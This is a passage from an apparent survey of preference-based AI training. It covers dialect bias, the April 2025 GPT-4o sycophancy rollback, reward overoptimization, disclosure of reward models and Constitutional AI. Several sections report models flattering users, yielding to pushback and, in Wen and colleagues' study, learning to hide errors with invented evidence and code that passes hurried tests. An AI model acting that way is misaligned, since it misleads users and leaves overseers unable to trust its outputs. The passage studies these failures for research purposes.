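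Changing the instructions given to raters may be the easiest remedy to carry over from toxicity labeling to preference rating. Telling raters that a prompt is in African American English, and that its grammar is not a mistake, would take little effort and could work as it did for toxicity labels. The same instruction might backfire with AI judges. When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in side-by-side comparisons, two of their three models became more biased.

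They also adapted a remedy used for classifiers, training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gaps for about half the traits when the model scored tweets separately, but results were inconsistent when it compared them directly, so a remedy that works on single items may fail on comparisons.

### An inherited prejudice and an altered way of losing the minority

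Dialect prejudice is an inherited harm. Toxicity classifiers learned it from annotators, and language models learned it from web text, so a chatbot would still have the prejudice from web text even without preference training. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, feedback training made the prejudice harder to notice but did not significantly change its covert form.

Preference training changes how minority views are lost. Majority voting already discarded them, but even when the developer keeps every vote, preference training can make a model almost always write the answer that only a modest majority preferred. For dialect, this is still a mathematical prediction. Better instructions and wider panels are worth carrying over because they improve the labels, but a developer also has to check how often the trained model still gives the answers that a large minority preferred.

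## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. By Monday it was withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. Sycophancy includes flattering users, agreeing with their mistaken claims, and giving up a correct answer because they object.

The dialect experiments concerned people whose preferences are outweighed by a majority's. With GPT-4o, training followed what users approved of, and the resulting model was bad for those same users.

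### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts within about a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and mentioned that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

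OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can also bring a whole conversation into training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

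An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer leads by

$$0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.22.$$

If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty for moving away from it has a weight of 0.1, then by the formula for the ideal policy, the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 73%, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the actual shift was.

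It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. The shorter account, however, describes thumbs feedback as a routine part of training. They could both be right if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way.

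### The tests before release

OpenAI got generally good results from its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and from an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

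The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says such tests measure things such as thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training rewards a model for earning thumbs up, an increase in thumbs up during a test shows that the training worked, but is little evidence that the answers improved. The testers' vague unease was more informative because nobody had trained the model to please them.

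By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT gets before each conversation. On Monday it began withdrawing the update completely, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, write fuller release notes, let users choose among default personalities, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Letting qualitative objections block a release is probably the most useful change, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Early testing could easily repeat the mistake if the volunteers also enjoy flattery.

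### The same mistake in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which learn from signals such as clicks and watch time, had a similar problem years earlier. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a post or staying on it for two minutes.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

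The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

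Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people wanted in general, but a bad one for politics. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably similar. OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users after Twitter became X. Their paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, still describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's stated values.

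When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people's considered choices also produced a feed that agreed with them.

The study covers one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. The re-ranking was exploratory and drew on only about twenty tweets per person. The comparison with chronological order is stronger evidence because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

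### Why the true score rises and then falls

Twitter and OpenAI both optimised a measurable stand-in for what people wanted. The danger, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows how this happens in RLHF.

Human ratings are too expensive for the thousands of measurements this requires, so researchers at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the large model had labelled, then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

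The true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and $R$ is the improvement over that starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight that earlier sections call $\beta$.

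The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. It is positive at first and reaches zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

After that, more training makes the answers worse. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the whole improvement is gone. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
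| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Meanwhile the smaller reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and for error, so quality still improves, but only by 1 point on average for every 2-point gain in the score.

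The decline must have another cause, and the researchers think it happens mostly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may score longer answers higher. At first the policy's answers improve as it adds useful detail. Later it adds padding, which the reward model still scores highly because the preference data contained no answers that were too long.

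Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later and was higher. More preference data helped too, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of data. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

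Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If a developer splits the distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra improvement of $\beta d \log k$. With the constants in the table, one run to $d = 5$ gains 0.98, while four rounds of 1.25 gain 4.4. This assumes the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up.

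The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Penalising long answers did not prevent the decline.

The formula covers only the gap between a reward model and its judge. In the experiment, the judge's score was the truth by definition, so it could not be fooled. Many ChatGPT users probably did prefer the flattering answers when they clicked. If so, the reward signal measured their approval accurately, but their approval differed from their interests, and more clicks would not have closed that gap.

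### Flattery in preference data

Unlike a recommender, a policy writes its own answers, so if raters tend to reward agreement, it can agree with anything a user says.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such a tendency in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

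The team next tested Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

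Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways during reinforcement learning. Its praise for a text depended more on whether the user liked the text, and it repeated the user's mistakes more often. But repetition of mistakes decreased when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so web text or instruction tuning must have contributed.

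More recent evidence suggests that raters are less fond of flattery than they had seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets and distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right.

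Some preference data did not favour flattery. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer may therefore be able to reduce flattery by changing who compares the answers and how it collects their preferences.

Training can widen a small gap in the data. Excluding ties, the odds in Anthropic's data are 35.5 to 24.9, or about 1.4 to 1. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, an ideal policy with a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn those odds into about 35 to 1. Real answers differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so 35 to 1 is an upper-end illustration.

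### Training that makes mistakes harder to spot

Because people like flattery, a policy can earn approval by flattering them. It can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to find. In a 2017 experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with language models and real evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The questions had answer keys and the programs had tests, so the researchers could tell when an evaluator was wrong.

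| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, careful judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely changed. Evaluators approved more because they caught fewer mistakes.

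After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code that often passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

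Training rewarded the models for answers that won approval, and hidden mistakes won more approval than obvious ones. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, and the experiment doesn't show that they intended to. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Evaluators with more time or better tools would have caught more errors. The programming reward came from automatic tests, which the researchers chose to imitate what hurried evaluators check, so the reading results are better evidence about rewards learned from human approval. An attempt to detect the problem from the models' internal activity did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed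 code.

### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy was still common in 2026, but it varied widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement, and the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised that rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

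*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user argued back and adapted to each reply. The models tended to give in as the pressure continued, but they may do better in everyday conversations, because the researchers favoured scenarios that had made another model fail. When told to prioritise accuracy, the models tended instead to become cold and ignore the feelings the user had expressed, which a developer who measures only sycophancy could mistake for success.

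A single sycophancy score can also hide which kind of pushback changes a model's answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven leading models on moral dilemmas, with a simulated user who either stated the opposite opinion or expressed mild doubt about the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated an opinion than when there was no pushback, but only 4.7 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for a stated opinion and 21.7 for doubt. Claude Opus 5 held its position in both cases. On arithmetic problems, which have correct answers, one model responded to pushback by redoing the work and correcting itself, which a simple count of changed answers would treat as sycophancy.

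All these studies tested finished models, so they don't show how much of the behaviour came from preference training.

### Advertising shaped persuasive text first

Advertisers were testing slogans on the public long before anyone trained a reward model, and headline writers adjust their headlines based on clicks. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm also changes what people write, because writers learn what it promotes. On this view, a recommender does produce text suited to its judge, through its influence on human authors.

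The objection is largely right about flattery. A chatbot is faster and can fit every sentence to one person's beliefs, while an advertiser usually writes for a group. An author can also decide that a popular headline is too dishonest to use. These differences are big, but they are of degree.

The objection is weaker against the results on misled evaluators. Milli and colleagues found the gap between engagement and preference by asking users, who knew which tweets they wanted. Wen and colleagues needed an answer key to find their gap, because the evaluators believed that the wrong answers were right. Dishonest advertisers fool customers too, but a customer's purchase is not normally used to test whether the product is safe. In RLHF, human approval is both the training target and, very often, the developer's evidence that training worked.

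### What is old and what is new

Preference-based training inherits the harm of over-optimisation. Platforms optimised for clicks past the point where users benefited, and preference-based training does the same with a learned score. It also alters the harm of flattery, because the preference step can strengthen flattery and fit it to each user. Removing that step would still leave some flattery, since Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

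Training that teaches a model to get mistakes past its own raters is the best candidate so far for a new harm. The models in Wen and colleagues' study also fooled people before they were optimised for approval, but that optimisation caused a large increase, and nothing in older systems closely resembles this effect. The evidence still comes from one set of experiments on small models.

The older remedies (surveys, delayed ratings and limits on how far training goes) can reduce the older problems of flattery and over-optimisation, but they do little when raters are sincerely mistaken. To catch those mistakes, developers need checks that don't depend on a hurried person's approval, such as answer keys, hidden tests, and experts with enough time to verify the work.

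## What developers disclose about preference data and reward models

Users did not learn that their thumbs-up ratings were part of GPT-4o's reward until OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update. Before then, outsiders had no way to find out what OpenAI was training the model to do.

### Three kinds of opacity

Nobody can fully interpret a neural network's weights. Even the developer, who has all of them, usually can't say why a model gave one answer and not another. This was already true of toxicity classifiers and of language models trained on web text. Preference-based training has the same problem, and RLHF adds the reward model, a second network that nobody can fully interpret.

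Outsiders also can't inspect most training data. Preference-based training inherited this problem too, since companies were already withholding their web text before they collected preference comparisons.

Preference-based training can hide a model's objective, unlike training only on web text, where the objective is publicly known to be predicting the next token. The RLHF formula in the first section is also public, but its reward $r$ depends on what the developer told its raters, which answers they chose, and what the reward model learned from those choices. Two companies could run identical code and train their models in opposite directions because one asked its raters to reward warmth and the other asked for bluntness.

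Recommender systems had hidden objectives before reward models did. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, anyone could see how much a reply counted compared with a like. A reward model contains no such list of what counts and by how much. Publishing it would be very useful because outsiders could test it, but its weights would be as hard to read as any other network's. Lambert and colleagues point out that anyone can look for flaws in a closed chatbot by talking to it, whereas outsiders can't query a private reward model, which the company may use again to train its next chatbot.

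### From a research paper to a few sentences

OpenAI was much more open in 2022. Chalkidis put ten questions to each model family's public documents, and the InstructGPT paper answers most of them well. It explains how OpenAI screened its contractors and links to their instructions. A rater saw between four and nine answers to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, noted problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the set. The paper also reports that raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A critic could learn of this difference only from this kind of disclosure. OpenAI kept the comparisons themselves private.

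In its August 2025 documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic and to follow its safety policies. Chalkidis found nothing there about who the raters were, how OpenAI chose the prompts or how many comparisons it used. It is also unclear whether people supplied any of the feedback.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed less over time. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons in 2022, along with screenshots of its instructions. Three years later, in its card for Claude 4, it stated briefly that several data work platforms manage the people who choose between outputs. Meta reported 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only a mixture of synthetic data and human data from vendors. Google's account for its open Gemma models was brief from the start. It reported collecting preference pairs from human raters and training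 a reward function on them.

Chalkidis alone graded each answer from 0 to 4, so another reader might grade some differently. The decline doesn't depend on borderline grades, though, because several questions that had detailed answers in 2022 had none by 2025. A bigger weakness is that none of the ten questions covers what raters earned or how the developer tested its reward model.

Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation for why developers disclose less. Chalkidis adds that companies have turned their attention to reasoning and agents, may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, and now rely more on feedback from models. Relying on models could justify writing less about human raters, but hardly less about the objective, because a model that judges answers also needs instructions. Some developers have published the principles they give it.

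### NVIDIA's open dataset

The chip company NVIDIA has disclosed much more about its preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that anyone may download and use commercially. The prompts come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and 17 models wrote the answers. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and the company Translated managed those for 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers and gave a short reason.

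The researchers also published the instructions, which told raters to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice. One of the examples is a question from someone who feels depressed or suicidal. Companies that train a reward model on this dataset therefore know that it contains almost no judgements about how to answer such a person, and that they need to get those judgements elsewhere.

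Rater instructions can also help explain a reward model's behaviour. NVIDIA asked its programming raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on one benchmark, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the instructions were responsible, since only correctness counts on that benchmark.

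They also found a bias towards length. A reward model trained on the English comparisons favoured the better of two short answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual comparisons, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets had different vendors, raters and prompts, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The data is public, so anyone can investigate it.

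The filtering deserves more suspicion. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the rest. Say that five raters score a pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and their scores are

$$-2,\; -2,\; -1,\; 2,\; 3.$$

The average of all five scores is 0, a tie, and the researchers did not train reward models on ties. But the three scores that agree most are −2, −2 and −1. Their average rounds to −2, so the pair enters training as a clear win for the first answer, without the scores of the two people who preferred the second. The researchers also dropped pairs if even the closest three scores were more than two points apart. They calculated their agreement statistic, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after all this filtering, so it is a poor guide to how often raters originally disagreed.

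Every rater consented, through the vendors, to the use of their judgements in training. The largest gap in disclosure is pay. Scale AI names the standards it follows and says that rates depend on skill, project and regional living costs. Translated says its active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage. Neither company gives an amount, so readers can't compare what programmers in Egypt and Ohio earned for the same judgement. These are also the vendors' own accounts, and the workers described in earlier sections gave very different accounts of Scale.

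The dataset is also limited because developers may not have used it to train any leading chatbot. Chalkidis notes that outsiders do not know how closely such public datasets resemble the private ones.

Data vendors are one reason so few preference datasets are public. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert recalls trying to buy preference data for publication while working at the AI company Hugging Face. For several contracts, legal negotiations with the sellers delayed or prevented publication. Hugging Face also could not fully see the raters' pay or working conditions, and asked for workers in the United States as a precaution. Other developers that don't disclose raters' pay may not know it either.

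### The transparency index

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure across the industry is an annual index led by Stanford researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

The drop exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour because only nine questions stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several of the others harder. Still, some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

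Disclosure about data labour is harder to track from year to year. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used questions such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports that companies averaged 50% on data labour that year and 34% on data. The 50% partly reflects new points that several companies earned by stating that they used no data labour.

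The 2025 edition has no separate labour score, but three of its twelve criteria on how companies acquire data concern labour. They cover where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the people who made it received, and their pay, location and protections. IBM met all twelve criteria, Google and Meta four each, and Anthropic three. OpenAI met one, so it met at most one of the labour criteria. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none, so they disclosed nothing adequate about labour.

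IBM's result shows that a company can answer every question and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the leading chatbot developers could do the same, because IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million, and IBM sells to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary users to ask about training data.

A high score also isn't a sign of good conduct. A company that paid its raters a dollar an hour would earn the point for disclosing it. If a contract forbids disclosure, Wan and colleagues generally give the point to a company that explains this clearly. None of the 100 questions is about reward models. One covers the learning objective at each stage of training, but a company could probably satisfy it by saying that it maximises a reward model's score, which would tell users little about the reward model itself.

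### Datasheets, model cards and their successors

Researchers proposed ways to document datasets before today's chatbots existed. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators use it to record why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what uses it is suitable for. They also record who collected the data and what those people were paid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues soon proposed model cards, which are similar documents for trained models and include a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people.

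Preference data needs further documentation because its labels are opinions. Readers need to know the exact instructions, how many people judged each pair, and how the developer handled disagreements. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework that Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, covers most of this. Developers who use it describe how they framed the task, whom they chose as annotators and why, which platform they used and how it treats workers, and whether the published data keeps individual judgements or only a combined label.

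A CrowdWorkSheet covers only the dataset, however. Reward Reports, which Thomas Gilbert, Lambert and others proposed in the same year, document what the designers of a reinforcement learning system chose to optimise, why they chose it and what happened after release. The designers update the report whenever the system changes. For a chatbot, they would also need to list each reward signal, its weight and the reward model's test results. If OpenAI had kept a public Reward Report for GPT-4o, the April 2025 entry would have listed the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

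Model cards are the only documentation format that chatbot developers have widely adopted, and they have become less useful as they spread. Wan and colleagues found that companies' cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information such as size and architecture. Companies readily publish test scores, which help sell a model. NVIDIA's appendix covers many of the questions in a CrowdWorkSheet without using the form. Chalkidis's survey covers papers, technical reports, and model and system cards, but no Reward Reports.

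### Two developers against a checklist

Casper and colleagues list what a company should disclose about RLHF, to the public or at least to auditors. They included each item because omitting it could hide a particular risk. For instance, nobody can judge whether a company's raters were unrepresentative, incompetent or malicious without knowing how the company chose them. If the prompts came from a public app, the company should also explain how it stopped people from poisoning the data.

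The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures with this list, using the findings of Chalkidis and of Wan and colleagues on 2025 models. Both companies have since replaced those models, and their newer documents may differ.

| Item on the list | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | No size, languages or subjects | No size, languages or subjects |
| Selection and training of raters | Nothing since InstructGPT | Outside platforms manage them |
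| Choice of prompts | Nothing since InstructGPT | Nothing since 2022 |
| Type of feedback | Last described for GPT-4 | Choosing preferred outputs and rating them by set criteria |
| Quality control of the feedback | Nothing recent on filtering | Nothing recent on filtering |
| Reward model's loss and treatment of disagreement | InstructGPT only | 2022 paper only |
| Tests of the finished model for risks | Published | Published |
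| Outside testing | Names the testers it contracts | Names the testers it contracts |
| Expected risks | Matches safeguards to risks | Matches safeguards to risks |
| Monitoring after release | 5 of the index's 7 points | 4 of the index's 7 points |

Another item on the list is an evaluation of the reward model, including attempts to break it. The table omits this because neither audit covered it.

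Both companies disclose a fair amount about how the finished model behaves but very little about the judgements that shaped it. Tests of the finished model matter more, since people use the policy, not the reward model. But the models described in the previous section had learned to give wrong answers that human evaluators accepted, and tests that rely on the same kind of evaluator could miss those errors. Outsiders would know better where to look for them if the companies disclosed how much time raters had and whether they could check facts.

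### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason for developers to withhold preference data. It is a good reason to withhold the comparisons themselves, because they are expensive and a rival could train on them immediately. It is a poor reason to withhold raters' wages or working conditions. A competitor might use the figures to poach raters, but recruiters already advertise what they pay.

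Developers can also argue that disclosing details would help people misuse the technology. Casper and colleagues accept that publishing whatever makes a model more capable could spread dangerous abilities, but they argue that a company can usually describe its safety measures without revealing how to reproduce those abilities. The index provides some support for this, since eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, even though one would expect them to be especially guarded about security.

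Disclosure could also make manipulation easier. Someone who knows exactly which user ratings enter training, and how much they count, could organise a campaign of false ones. Anyone with a copy of the reward model could use it to find text that scores far too highly. These risks justify keeping details of current systems private, but not withholding a description of how a company recruited its raters two years ago.

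Legal risk probably matters too, though it is a less appealing reason to give in public. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright lawsuits against several developers, which discourage openness about training data, and suggest that reporting a model's risks could invite legal claims from people the model harms.

Casper and colleagues propose addressing the legitimate concerns through private disclosure to auditors. An auditor could read the instructions, sample the comparisons and test the reward model without publishing any of them. This would work well for the technical items, provided the developer can't replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. It would help raters less, because someone deciding whether to take a job, or a union negotiating over one, can't use a wage figure in a confidential report.

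### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The requirement applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It took effect in August 2025, with penalties due to follow a year later. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to improve disclosure about training data, though they note that the Act requires these developers to publish little else.

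The Act refers to content used for training and does not limit this to web text, so the summary should cover preference data. The summary probably won't reveal much about that data. A company could report that it bought human comparisons from vendors without disclosing the raters' instructions or pay. A reward model is not training content, and neither is the weight a company gives to each signal.

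The Act separately requires technical documentation, available to regulators on request, that covers what the developer designed the model to optimise for. This comes much closer to disclosing the hidden objective and is a form of the private disclosure that Casper and colleagues suggest. Its value will depend on whether regulators ask for details or accept a sentence about helpfulness and safety.

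### Inherited secrecy and an altered objective

Preference-based training inherits unreadable weights and secret data from earlier machine learning, but it changes the problem of hidden objectives. Recommender systems also had hidden objectives, but a platform could write its formula on a page, whereas much of a chatbot's objective exists only in a reward model, a network trained on private human judgements. A company that dropped the preference step would have no reward model to hide, though outsiders still couldn't see the examples it used for instruction tuning.

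The older remedies work well for preference data. NVIDIA has shown that a company can publish its instructions, vendors and filtering rules. Other companies mostly lack the willingness to do the same, along with contracts that let them disclose what they bought. Documents are not enough for the objective, because a Reward Report can describe only what a company meant to reward. Finding out what the reward model actually rewards requires giving someone outside the company access to test it.

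## Replacing human raters with AI feedback

Reward models learn from judgements, and developers increasingly get these from other models instead of people. This substitution helps test which harms come from human ranking, because those harms should disappear when people stop ranking.

### How Constitutional AI works

The best-known version is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a model guided by 16 written principles.

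They started with a model they had trained by ordinary RLHF to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it typically complied. They then told the model to criticise its answer as one of the principles specified, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

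The next stage closely follows RLHF. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received the conversation, the answers labelled A and B, and one principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a label could be 70 to 30 instead of a plain win for one answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

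When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained policy gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% fixed this. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of 0.41.

People still supplied much of the judgement. They wrote the principles, which the paper describes as chosen ad hoc, and the worked examples that the models followed. They also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest. The judge labelled one comparison for each of these prompts, but people had made the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, or 43% of the preference data. Crowd workers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models.

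These workers found the new models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under earlier instructions that probably led workers to reward evasive answers. In the new tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained a refusal. The result is therefore evidence that rewriting a principle is easier than collecting new labels, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

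### Marking schemes and automatic checks

Anthropic still trains its models with written principles. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, and anyone may reuse the document without permission.

Other developers use an AI judge to mark each answer against criteria written for that prompt. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long answers from them. A judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise the weighted score.

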